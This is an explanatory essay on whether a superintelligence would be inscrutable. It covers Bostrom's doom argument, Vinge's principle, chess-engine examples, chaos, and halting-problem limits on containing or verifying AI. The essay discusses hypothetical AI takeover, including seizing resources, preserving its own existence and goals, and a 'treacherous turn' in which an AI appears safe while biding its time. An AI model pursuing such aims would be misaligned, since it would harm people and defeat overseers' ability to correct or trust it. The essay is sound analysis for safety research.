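# Would a superintelligence be inscrutable to humans, and what would that mean for predictions of doom?

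## What does it mean to call a superintelligence inscrutable?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, in a passage that the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing such systems, defines them as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks".

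All of these definitions concern performance. Bostrom's leaves open how anyone would build a superintelligence, and none of them mentions whether people could understand it. Many who warn about superintelligence add that its makers would not understand it because it would be too complex, too clever or too alien. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from these definitions and needs a separate argument.

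The warnings take the form of doom narratives, which are accounts of how AI leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *The Problem* (2024), by the Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines one. It argues that AI progress does not stop at the human level, that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that a system that capable with the wrong goals would be lethal. It concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Other narratives follow one imagined machine. The best known is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that uses all its intelligence to make as many paperclips as possible, whatever happens to people.

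### Bostrom's argument for doom

The most influential argument behind these narratives comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, by the legal philosopher John Danaher, sets it out in three premises. The first superintelligence could, because it came first, gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence, including humans, and so take control of the future. It would not necessarily be benevolent, since almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. And whatever its final goal, it would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit, including resources that people need to live and the matter in their own bodies. Bostrom concludes that "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". He claims only that the machine *may* have this power, *could easily* have alien goals,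 and *would likely* have reasons to seek resources. His argument therefore supports a serious possibility of extinction, which is a weaker conclusion than the institute's forecast.

Bostrom calls the premise about goals the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and argues that a system can apply that skill to any goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. Critics object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them, a view for which Danaher has some sympathy. Bostrom replies that a system could be superb at working out means while lacking whatever faculty makes moral truths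 motivating. The reply succeeds, but partly because he defines intelligence so narrowly. It shows that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but the thesis doesn't address how likely anyone is to build one.

The premise about resources rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to keep acquiring resources without limit. Suppose an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count. Each check would be worth a little less than the one before, but still worth doing if the AI gave up nothing to get the resources and had no better use for them. Bostrom adds that hoarding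 may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to put raw matter to use, or for one that has rivals of similar power.

### Four claims under one word

Danaher quotes a strong statement of inscrutability by the engineer Kevin Warwick, from James Barrat's 2013 book on AI risk. Warwick thought that people would not be able to understand why a superintelligent machine makes its decisions. He asked how you can reason or bargain with a machine that is "thinking in dimensions you can't conceive of".

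It sounds like a single claim. But people who call a system inscrutable may mean any of four things:

- Opacity of mechanism: people cannot say how the system's internal workings produce its behaviour.
- Unpredictability of action: people cannot say in advance what the system will do.
- Uncertainty about goals: people cannot tell what outcomes the system is steering towards.
- Incomprehensibility: people could not grasp the system's reasons even if they had a full and truthful explanation of them.

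People can know how a chess engine works and what its goal is without being able to predict its moves. Stockfish is a free program that plays better than any human, even on old hardware, and can search more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest machines. Its programmers built it to win. Its source code is public, so anyone who reads programs can see how the search works. The engine tries a move, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent. But nobody can reliably predict its next move in a difficult position. A person who could do that every time would play as well as the engine does, which is the idea behind Vinge's principle.

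People can sometimes understand a superintelligence's reasons too, at least afterwards. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) imagines a superintelligent chess program that gives up its queen and then justifies the sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. A competent player can go through those moves and see that they work. A quiet pawn move that the engine picks because it scores slightly better across millions of lines has no such short proof. The engine could print out every line it searched, but the printout would hardly help anyone understand the move. Yampolskiy makes the same point about turning a neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read and still not understand.

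Older versions of Stockfish scored positions by rules that people had written and could read. Its developers removed that handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, and a neural network now does the scoring. The network's numbers are as public as the rest of the program, but they come from training, and a chess player can't learn from reading them why one position scores higher than another. People can still read how the engine searches, but not really how it scores positions. The change made the engine more opaque without making its goal any less clear.

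Endgame tablebases are a different case, because their moves can be baffling even to people who understand how they were computed. A tablebase is a complete list of the best moves in positions with only a few pieces left, and ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* describes how programmers compute one. They start from checkmate and work backwards. They mark with a one every position in which the attacker can mate at once, with a two every position in which all the defender's legal moves lead to a one, and with a three every position in which the attacker can reach a two. They continue until there are no positions left to mark. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson did this for queen against rook, which took 1,900,000 positions. The method is simple enough for a child to follow, and anyone with the list can look up the next move. But in some of the longer endings, even grandmasters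 who know that the goal is checkmate cannot see what the moves are for.

Humans are the opposite case. A 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber points out that we can't see how many processes in our own brains work, even though we can observe their inputs and outputs, and that scholars recognised similar hidden mechanisms in nature and society long before computers. People still predict their colleagues fairly well without any neuroscience, because they know roughly what their colleagues want. A hidden mechanism is therefore a weak reason for alarm on its own, but a stronger one when there is no other way to find out what a system is aiming at.

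A superintelligence might differ most from a chess engine in how uncertain we are about its goals. Bostrom's argument depends heavily on that uncertainty. It also requires the superintelligence's actions to be somewhat unpredictable, since people could otherwise block each move as it came. But it doesn't require the reasons for those actions to be incomprehensible. A paperclip maximiser would be just as dangerous even though its reasons would be easy to understand (its goal is to make paperclips).

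Warwick makes a different claim. Taken literally, "dimensions you can't conceive of" means incomprehensibility, where the reasons themselves lie outside human thought and no explanation would help. His question about bargaining then shifts to uncertainty about goals. A trader can strike a deal with a far cleverer trader without following their reasoning, provided the first trader knows what the other wants and has some of it to offer. If people could not bargain with a superintelligence, the more likely causes are that they did not know its goals, could not trust its promises, or had nothing it needed.

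### How much is hidden, and from whom

Each of the four claims also comes in stronger and weaker versions. Total inscrutability means that people can know nothing useful about the system, while partial inscrutability means that they can know some things and not others. Bostrom holds a partial view. He grants that a superintelligence might be opaque to human analysis in certain respects, but argues that predicting its behaviour "need not be intractable". People might know its goal if its designers had succeeded in giving it one. If it had been copied from a human brain, people might expect it to keep some human motives. Even if neither were true, they could still expect it to pursue the means that nearly every goal requires. Warwick's wording, by contrast, implies that people could know very little about a superintelligence.

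What people cannot understand in practice, with their present tools and time, also differs from what they could not understand in principle. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) drew a closely related distinction for scientific computing. He calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know every element of the process that matters for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. His example is computer simulation, in which the steps are too fast and too many for any person or group to check each one.

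Under this definition, opacity is relative to someone, so a system may be opaque to its users and not to its engineers, or to every human and not to another machine. Ordinary opacity is also relative to a time, so it can end. Humphreys considers what would happen if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only solve numerically, and accepts that the opacity between the model and its application would then disappear. People still could not follow the billions of numerical steps, but they could follow another route to the answer. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence would be inscrutable in principle has to rule out such shortcuts, and a large number of steps does not rule them out.

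The definition is also demanding, since a process is opaque to people if they don't know even one relevant element of it. Humphreys leaves readers to define partial and full opacity. San Pedro takes up the idea in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* and argues that opacity in general comes in degrees. That seems right for AI, where the useful question is usually which facts people lack and whether they need them for the decision they are making.

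Yampolskiy sets the standard for an explanation too high. He argues that some of a superintelligence's decisions will never be explainable, "even in principle", but he requires an explanation to be both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that names the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed, while one that lists all hundred with their weights is useless to the applicant. But if a loan-scoring program already fails this test, failing it cannot be what sets a superintelligence apart. Lenders and regulators also manage with explanations that are far from completely accurate. The more worrying claim, that people could not have even a rough explanation good enough to act on, needs a separate argument.

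The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), identified three sources of opacity in machine learning: companies and states keep their systems secret, most people cannot read code, and systems at scale perform mathematical operations on so many variables at once that they do not fit the way people reason, so even experts with full access struggle to understand them. Disclosure would address the first, and education or independent experts the second. These remedies would not help much with the third, which is the only one that bears on the claim that a superintelligence would baffle its own makers. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulation and machine learning does not arise from the observer's limitations, contrary to accounts such as Humphreys's that attribute all opacity to them. If so, training observers better would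 not be enough to remove the opacity in those cases.

These distinctions matter because inscrutability makes a superintelligence more frightening but also makes doom harder to predict. People cannot easily check, correct or negotiate with something they do not understand. Behaviour that looks safe is also less reassuring when they cannot see the reasons for it, since a machine that was only biding its time (Bostrom's "treacherous turn") would look just as safe. But to predict doom, people have to say what the machine would want and do. Anyone who believes that a superintelligence would seize the resources people live on, for example, must think that human reasoning about goals and means still applies to such a mind, which Warwick's remark puts in doubt. If its thinking really ran in dimensions nobody can conceive of, nobody could say that it would want resources or want to go on existing.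 Someone who claims both that a superintelligence would be inscrutable and that it would bring doom therefore needs to explain which parts of its conduct people can still foresee, and why those parts.

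## Why can people not predict the moves of a smarter agent, and what can they predict?

The usual answer is that people could not predict a superintelligence's individual moves but could predict the outcome. In the standard example, a beginner playing chess against a strong engine knows almost nothing about how the game will go except that the engine will win.

You cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because if you could, you would be as smart yourself. This is called Vinge's principle, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer whose editor once rejected a story about an amplified human mind on the grounds that nobody could write it. *Vinge's Law* gives the rule for fiction, which is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. It appears on Arbital, a reference site that carries much of the AI writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the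 AI theorist who worded the rule this way and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues for this using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position without a machine's help could play those moves and match it. You don't play that well, so you cannot predict them all. Its programmers also gave up the ability to predict its moves when they set out to build something that played better than they did.

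This only rules out predicting *every* move. Anyone can guess that Deep Blue will recapture a queen, and a decent club player might guess many of its moves in a quiet game. But a player who matched nine out of ten of its moves would have to rely on their own skill for the tenth, and one bad move can lose a game.

A reader of Arbital's page objected that Deep Blue's program is a list of instructions, so a patient person could carry them out on paper and get each move exactly right. That is true, and the principle as Arbital states it allows for this, since it concerns prediction without machine aid. But someone who checked one position every second, without sleeping, would need nearly sixteen years to get through what Stockfish can search in one second on the fastest machines. So Vinge's principle describes what people can't do in the time they have, and doesn't show that the moves are beyond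 human understanding in principle.

Being smarter than someone doesn't make them easy to predict either. In *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan describes a model that forecasts human chess players' moves from the values strong engines give to each possible move and a few numbers for the player's skill. The engines calculate much further ahead than the humans do, but the model still gives odds for each move instead of naming the one the player will choose. If people are hard to predict even with the help of much stronger engines, then being unpredictable is not, on its own, a sign of intelligence.

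### Predicting the end without the middle

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's moves while being fairly sure of the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* says that as an agent gets smarter, people should become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. Yudkowsky uses this to reject the view that we "can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves". He and Nate Soares repeat the point on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* with "in some respects, but not in every respect", and give the example of Stockfish 17, which they could predict would beat them even though they could not predict its moves.

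Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives a more everyday example. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. At each junction you can't predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight, but you can confidently predict that it will end up at the airport.

The airport forecast is odd because it gives the end of the journey and none of the middle. It doesn't even require you to know which part of the city you started from. Astronomers, by contrast, predict where the planets will be by starting from where they are now and running a model forward step by step. Sometimes a shortcut makes the steps unnecessary. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, you can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing each turn. But the same shortcut also gives the answer for any minute in between, such as minute 37.

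The forecast does require you to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the roads. If any of these is false, the forecast is much less reliable.

Yudkowsky also asks what it means to believe that Kasparov plays better than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", when a weak player would guess the same next move for both. He answers that the belief is about how the game ends. Someone who holds it expects the final position to be one of the vast number in which Kasparov has won, and a single game can be evidence against the belief.

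### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment on Arbital separates the two kinds of forecast completely. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for each legal move. You can be well calibrated without being good at predicting the moves. If there are 20 legal moves, you could give each of them 5 per cent, and moves you gave 5 per cent would be played 5 per cent of the time.

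Imagine a second player, RandomBlue, which has no chess knowledge. In every position, it chooses its move at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves. If you think there is a 60 per cent chance that Deep Blue will castle, RandomBlue castles 60 per cent of the time. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because RandomBlue plays from your own guesses and, unlike you, sometimes acts on the bad ones.

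Suppose, for example, that in each position one move looks to you like a terrible blunder, and you give it a 5 per cent chance of being played. Over forty moves, you should expect about two of these from either player. RandomBlue has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^40) of playing at least one. Most of the ones it plays will be real blunders, but when Deep Blue plays one, you have probably misjudged the move.

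This is because Deep Blue plays a move only if it estimates that it will do better after that move than after any other legal move, including the one you thought was best. So when it plays a move you didn't expect, you learn that the move is better than you thought, and that your position is probably worse. RandomBlue's choice depends only on your list and on chance, so an unexpected move from it gives you no reason to think the move is better than you thought, and is good news for you.

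Someone with unlimited computing power could not give Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same probability of making each move but different chances of winning, because the moves determine the result. For each possible game that Deep Blue wins, they could multiply together the probabilities of all the moves in it, then add up the results to get Deep Blue's chance of winning. The same calculation for RandomBlue would use the same probabilities and give the same total. If they still believed that Deep Blue would do better, they would have to change their forecasts of its moves.

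Nobody can do that sum for chess. People base their beliefs about the result on other things, such as Deep Blue's record or a general understanding of how it searches, and they can't make those beliefs fully consistent with their guesses about each move. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website that the rules of chess determine all the possible games, but no player, not even Stockfish, knows everything that follows from them. A surprising move by a stronger player reveals some of what the weaker player had missed.

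The inference depends on knowing which kind of player you are facing. Yudkowsky used a forerunner of RandomBlue in an earlier post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, and a commenter there pointed out that someone who moves completely at random is also unpredictable, but that each surprise from such an opponent makes you more confident of beating them. Kasparov seems to have misjudged this in a real game. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of Deep Blue's designers said that a glitch in the first game of the 1997 match prevented it from selecting a move it had analysed. It played a random move instead, and Kasparov took this for deep strategy. Boyd (2015) quotes the statistician Nate Silver's view that Kasparov thought the move "must be a sign of superior intelligence". Kasparov won that game, and nobody can say how much the episode affected the rest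 of his play.

### How sure should anyone be of the winner?

Chess players have a formula for this. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results, and it predicts the score between two players as

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the first player's rating lead and E is that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. For equal players d is 0 and E is 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 10^(−2), or 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, which is about 0.99. The stronger player should take roughly 99 points from 100 games. No moves appear anywhere in the formula. It works for players whose moves nobody can guess, because all it needs is the difference in strength.

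The Deep Blue matches also show that confidence about who will win comes from a large, known gap in skill. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, as Horgan reported in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. The slides of *Chess and Informatics* give the score of the 1997 match as 3.5–2.5 to the machine, which alone corresponds to a rating lead of only about 58 points. Most people could not have predicted Deep Blue's moves in either year, and nobody could have been sure who would win, so being unable to predict the moves does not make the result more certain.

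Even a very large rating gap does not guarantee that the stronger player wins. *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (Ris, 2026) goes through a game from the Asian Esports Chess Cup in which a young Thai player, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, beat the grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. Against an opponent rated about 2700, a player rated 1858 has an expected score of less than 0.01. Esipenko missed several strong attacking chances.

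### Playing without a rook

The Elo formula assumes that both players start with the same pieces. If the better player starts with fewer, their advantage in skill may not be enough to win. Games played by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, now provide a good deal of data on how much material a far better player can do without. Volunteers have adapted the engine to play humans on the website Lichess without some of its pieces, and trained it to exploit the mistakes that humans tend to make.

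Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, a chess engine, won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it started without a rook. Chess players had long assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat anyone. Nineteen strong players took part in the tournament, and the organisers offered them prize money for wins and draws. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. In the rook games, Leela scored 0.71 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so Leela without a rook played like a person rated 2321.

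The humans rarely lost through simple blunders. Leela kept the positions so complicated that the players eventually overlooked something. By Stockfish's measure of accuracy, nobody won a game with less than 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

Humans do much better against Leela when they have more time to think. In blitz games with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, Leela started without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that humans play these games about 600 rating points better at the slow speed than in blitz. At the slow speed, the project expects Leela to be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and with one rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight.

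Humans can still beat Leela when its handicap is larger. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won by 20 points to 14 after losing the first day.

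Such figures probably overstate the engine's strength. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Jeremy Gillen collected the results of many online games at different handicaps and noticed that his own results were a little better than he would expect from the data. He suspects that people who start winning stop playing or choose a harder setting, while people who are losing keep trying. Many players may also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. These problems affect the public games more than the Jerusalem tournament, which had fixed rounds and prizes.

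One of Gillen's readers, who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess in their life, beat Leela on about the tenth attempt when Leela started without its bishops and knights. The reader traded off pieces until Leela had only a few possible moves, then checked that each one was safe. This is a sensible way to play against a much cleverer opponent, because it makes the game simple enough to work out.

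So a player with a big enough head start beats a smarter opponent, and nobody can forecast the winner from intelligence alone. But experienced players were wrong about how big the head start had to be. In chess, they could find out by playing thousands of games. Humans would start with large advantages over a new superintelligence, since they already run the factories, power stations and armies, but there is no comparable record of how much those advantages would help.

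### Too simple or too chaotic

Arbital notes an exception to Vinge's principle. In an extremely simple, closed domain, people may already know the best way to play, in which case no agent can do better in ways they can't foresee. In noughts and crosses, for example, most people learn as children how to force a draw, and a superintelligence could do no better against them. They might not be able to guess which of several equally good squares it would choose, but the choice wouldn't change the result.

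This exception requires the domain to be closed as well as simple. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. A system that acts in the wider world has no short list of legal moves. People could rely on the exception only if they could keep the system inside a small domain and be sure they had thought of every way out.

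In domains at the other extreme, nobody can predict or steer very well. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits what any intelligence can foresee. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days ahead, but beyond about ten days they are worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place and time of year.

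This can happen quickly in pinball. In an idealised machine with three round bumpers, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. If someone knew the position to within the width of an atom, about 10^(−10) metres, then after twelve bounces the uncertainty would be 5^12 times larger, or roughly 2.4 centimetres, which is too large to predict whether the ball will hit a bumper or miss it. Making the first measurement five times more precise would extend the prediction by only one bounce.

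*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, which also published Heninger and Johnson's essay, applies this to stories about superintelligence. In one kind of story, an AI in a sealed box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends in human extinction. AI Impacts calls such plans ridiculous because the chain would include a step that no intelligence could predict. Heninger and Johnson also think that some human behaviour may be inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

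The argument from chaos works well against plans that depend on long chains of exact predictions, but it is much weaker against the general claim that a superintelligence would get its way. A reply called *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that humans live in the same chaotic world and achieve a great deal in it. Chaos would protect people only if they had already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and nobody has shown that they have. Agents can also control chaotic systems or avoid them. A double pendulum moves chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright. AI Impacts itself says that people can partly control the weather by adjusting what they do every day, and that a pinball player can try to keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. One reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* added that a competent planner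 would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

The reply doesn't show how much predictable structure is left to find, and its author says that any estimate depends on a prior guess. AI Impacts takes the middle view that chaos may make a superintelligence's advantage smaller than people expect, but probably not close to zero. Vingean uncertainty is therefore most useful for forecasting in domains that are too complicated for people to work out but regular enough for a smarter agent to steer. Chess fits this description almost perfectly, but it is much harder to say how well politics, war and markets fit it.

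### The goal has to be known

All of these forecasts depend on knowing what the other side is trying to do. Yudkowsky writes in *Belief in Intelligence* that he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because he knows and understands Kasparov's goals. If someone secretly reversed Stockfish's scoring so that it tried to get itself checkmated, it would be just as skilful and its moves would be just as hard to guess, but anyone who bet on it to win would lose.

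Smaller misunderstandings about the goal can also lead to wrong predictions. Leela is configured for an opponent strong enough to score half the points at the given handicap, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. In Jerusalem the weaker players accepted these draws and the stronger ones played on. This is partly why Leela's performance rating was higher against the titled players (2417) than against the whole field (2321). Someone who knew only that Leela was trying to win would not have expected this difference.

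People can sometimes infer an agent's goal from the results of its actions. Arbital suggests that if one short description fits the outcomes of an agent's past actions, observers may guess that the agent wants such outcomes and expect more of them. This would work for a chess engine, whose games keep ending with its opponent in checkmate. It is less reliable for an agent that has a reason to hide its aims.

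Yudkowsky and Soares write that as AIs get smarter, it becomes easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". In chess, everyone knows that the destination is a win. If a superintelligence's goals are unknown, we can predict from this only that it would succeed at something. Predicting extinction requires a further argument about what agents with many different goals would have in common.

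## Could a superintelligence think thoughts that no human could understand?

A superintelligence may well be able to think thoughts that no human could understand, but nobody has shown this. Such thoughts would be incomprehensible to us even with a full and truthful explanation. Some defenders of the idea argue from the length of proofs and the limits of human intelligence, some from theorems in computer science, and some from a comparison between humans and animals. The best-known theorems have the least to do with human understanding, although they sound the most decisive.

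### Explanations that are too long or too hard

Yampolskiy calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it. These definitions are nearly equivalent. An incomprehensible decision is always unexplainable, and an unexplainable decision is also incomprehensible if "comprehensible" means that at least one human could completely understand the explanation. The definitions differ only when the explanation is for a particular person, such as a loan applicant who knows no statistics.

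In his main argument for unexplainability, Yampolskiy compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing any of it. An explanation has to be shorter than a printout of the whole system to be useful, but it also has to keep everything that mattered to the decision. There are 2^N strings of N bits and only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no lossless method can shorten them all. Any given method can shorten fewer than one in 500 of them by ten bits or more.

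But this argument counts all possible strings, most of which look like the results of coin tosses. A trained AI system is not a random string. Training works because the world has patterns the system can learn, and patterns make compression possible. So the counting argument shows that some possible decisions have no short explanation, but not that a superintelligence would make any of them. Yampolskiy also considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, and rejects the idea because such an AI would not always make the best decision. That is a real drawback, but people accept similar ones elsewhere. Building codes limit architects to designs that engineers can check, even when an uncheckable design might be cheaper.

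His case for incomprehensibility starts from the idea that a perfect explanation of a decision would be a proof that it was correct. Proofs can be too long for anyone to read through, or too complex to hold in mind. A result in logic supports the point about length. In any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, no computable rule can use a theorem's length to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. With such a rule, a computer could determine whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to the limit, and logicians showed in the 1930s that no computer can determine this for every statement. So some short theorems have no proof that a person could read in a lifetime.

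But a superintelligence acting in the world would rarely have a proof of this kind. It would be working from incomplete evidence, and its reasons would have to fit in its memory and be quick enough to use. They might still be more than a human could follow, but the existence of enormous proofs doesn't show that they would be.

Yampolskiy also argues that humans could never fully understand some other possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. This is true only if fully understanding something means having a separate mental state for each of its states. A child can understand how a counter works, even one with enough digits to have more possible states than a brain.

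Yampolskiy's last argument is about the gap in intelligence. Adults tell small children that a stork brings babies, and he expects the gap between a superintelligence and the cleverest human to be wider than the gap between those adults and children. He suggests that people could never understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. This number doesn't mean much, because IQ measures how rare a person's score is and doesn't pick out any set of ideas. A score of 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, which the scale would give to fewer than one person in 10^23. The child will also understand where babies come from in ten years, whereas Yampolskiy's argument depends on a gap that no amount of learning would close.

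### What the halting problem rules out

The halting problem is to work out, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give an informal version of the proof for AI. Suppose you had a checker that could correctly predict, for any AI, whether it would always behave well. You could then build an AI that runs a copy of the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this AI, so no checker can be right about every AI.

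Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting problem to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They imagine a procedure that can tell whether any given program will harm people. They then describe a program that runs some other program T, sealed off from the world, and does something harmful once T has finished. This program harms people only if T stops, so anyone who could tell whether it was harmful could also tell whether T stops. Since T could be any program, they would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible. So no such procedure exists.

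Harm is one of many properties that no procedure can correctly check for in every program. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, extends this limit to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. It does not cover properties of how a program is written, such as whether it is more than a hundred lines long. Alfonseca and colleagues add that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived, because being superintelligent is also a property of what a program does.

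These proofs are about all possible programs, including ones designed to defeat the checker. They leave open whether people could check a particular program built to be easy to check. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that an algorithm can solve the halting problem for some programs. Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can never fully control advanced AI. But he accepts that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof applies only to arbitrary programs, and that people can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses.

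A checker can also be useful without answering every question. If it can return "don't know", and people run only the programs it has cleared, it can block every harmful program, although it will also block many harmless ones. Compilers for many programming languages already work this way. They reject any program that might confuse a number with a piece of text, including some that never would.

To extend their proof from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any computation, that its input can be as complicated as the state of the world, and that its available commands include one that harms people. The last assumption is important because an ordinary programming language on an isolated computer can also run any computation, but has no command that harms people. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification, which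 means proving that a program meets its specification, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not do its job under such restrictions. That may be right, but it is a judgement about engineering and not part of the proof.

Melo and colleagues are more hopeful. Engineers can build an endless list of provably safe AIs if they start with a few operations they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. They can also filter an AI they don't understand, using a separate program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The program needs an output to check, so the AI must be certain to stop, which its designers can ensure by cutting it off after a fixed number of steps.

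The word "resolve" is too strong in the title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025). If a machine always stops and its inputs have a fixed size, someone could in principle test every input. But a prompt of only 40 seven-bit characters has 2^280 (about 10^84) possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The filter avoids this problem, but someone has to write a program that recognises harmful outputs, and Melo and colleagues accept that this is the main difficulty.

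In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that their approach works only for one fixed machine. He accepts that people could in principle check a single finite system by exhaustive search. But he proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will remain safe after it next rewrites itself. His proof assumes that the AI can run any computation and rewrite itself in any computable way, and that the rewriting rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

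Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they do, but the proof does not establish this. A method may work for a particular self-modifying program even if none works for all of them. For example, a program that rewrites itself every night to print the next day's date never stops changing, yet anyone can see that it will never do anything worse than print a date. Still, the more freely a system can rewrite itself, the more it resembles the arbitrary programs that these theorems cover, so a superintelligence with no limits on how it changed itself would be very hard to certify.

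These theorems limit a superintelligence as well as humans. No algorithm can solve the halting problem in general, including any that a superintelligence could run. Incomprehensibility is a different issue, because it concerns answers that a superintelligence would have and people could not follow.

### Theorems about explanation

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an AI as a fixed rule that gives an output for every input, and an explanation as a simpler rule that imitates it. Rao measures a rule's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and proves that an explanation much simpler than the AI must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the short program that computes the explanation would also compute the AI, so the AI would be no more complex than its explanation.

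Suppose a program squares any number you give it, except for one randomly chosen 1,000-digit number, for which it prints zero. A complete description has to include that number, which takes more than 3,300 bits. The description "it squares numbers" is far shorter and is wrong for only that number. Rao's theorem guarantees an error somewhere, but the error may be so rare that nobody ever encounters it. If the program instead deleted your files when given that number, the exception might be the only thing about the program worth knowing.

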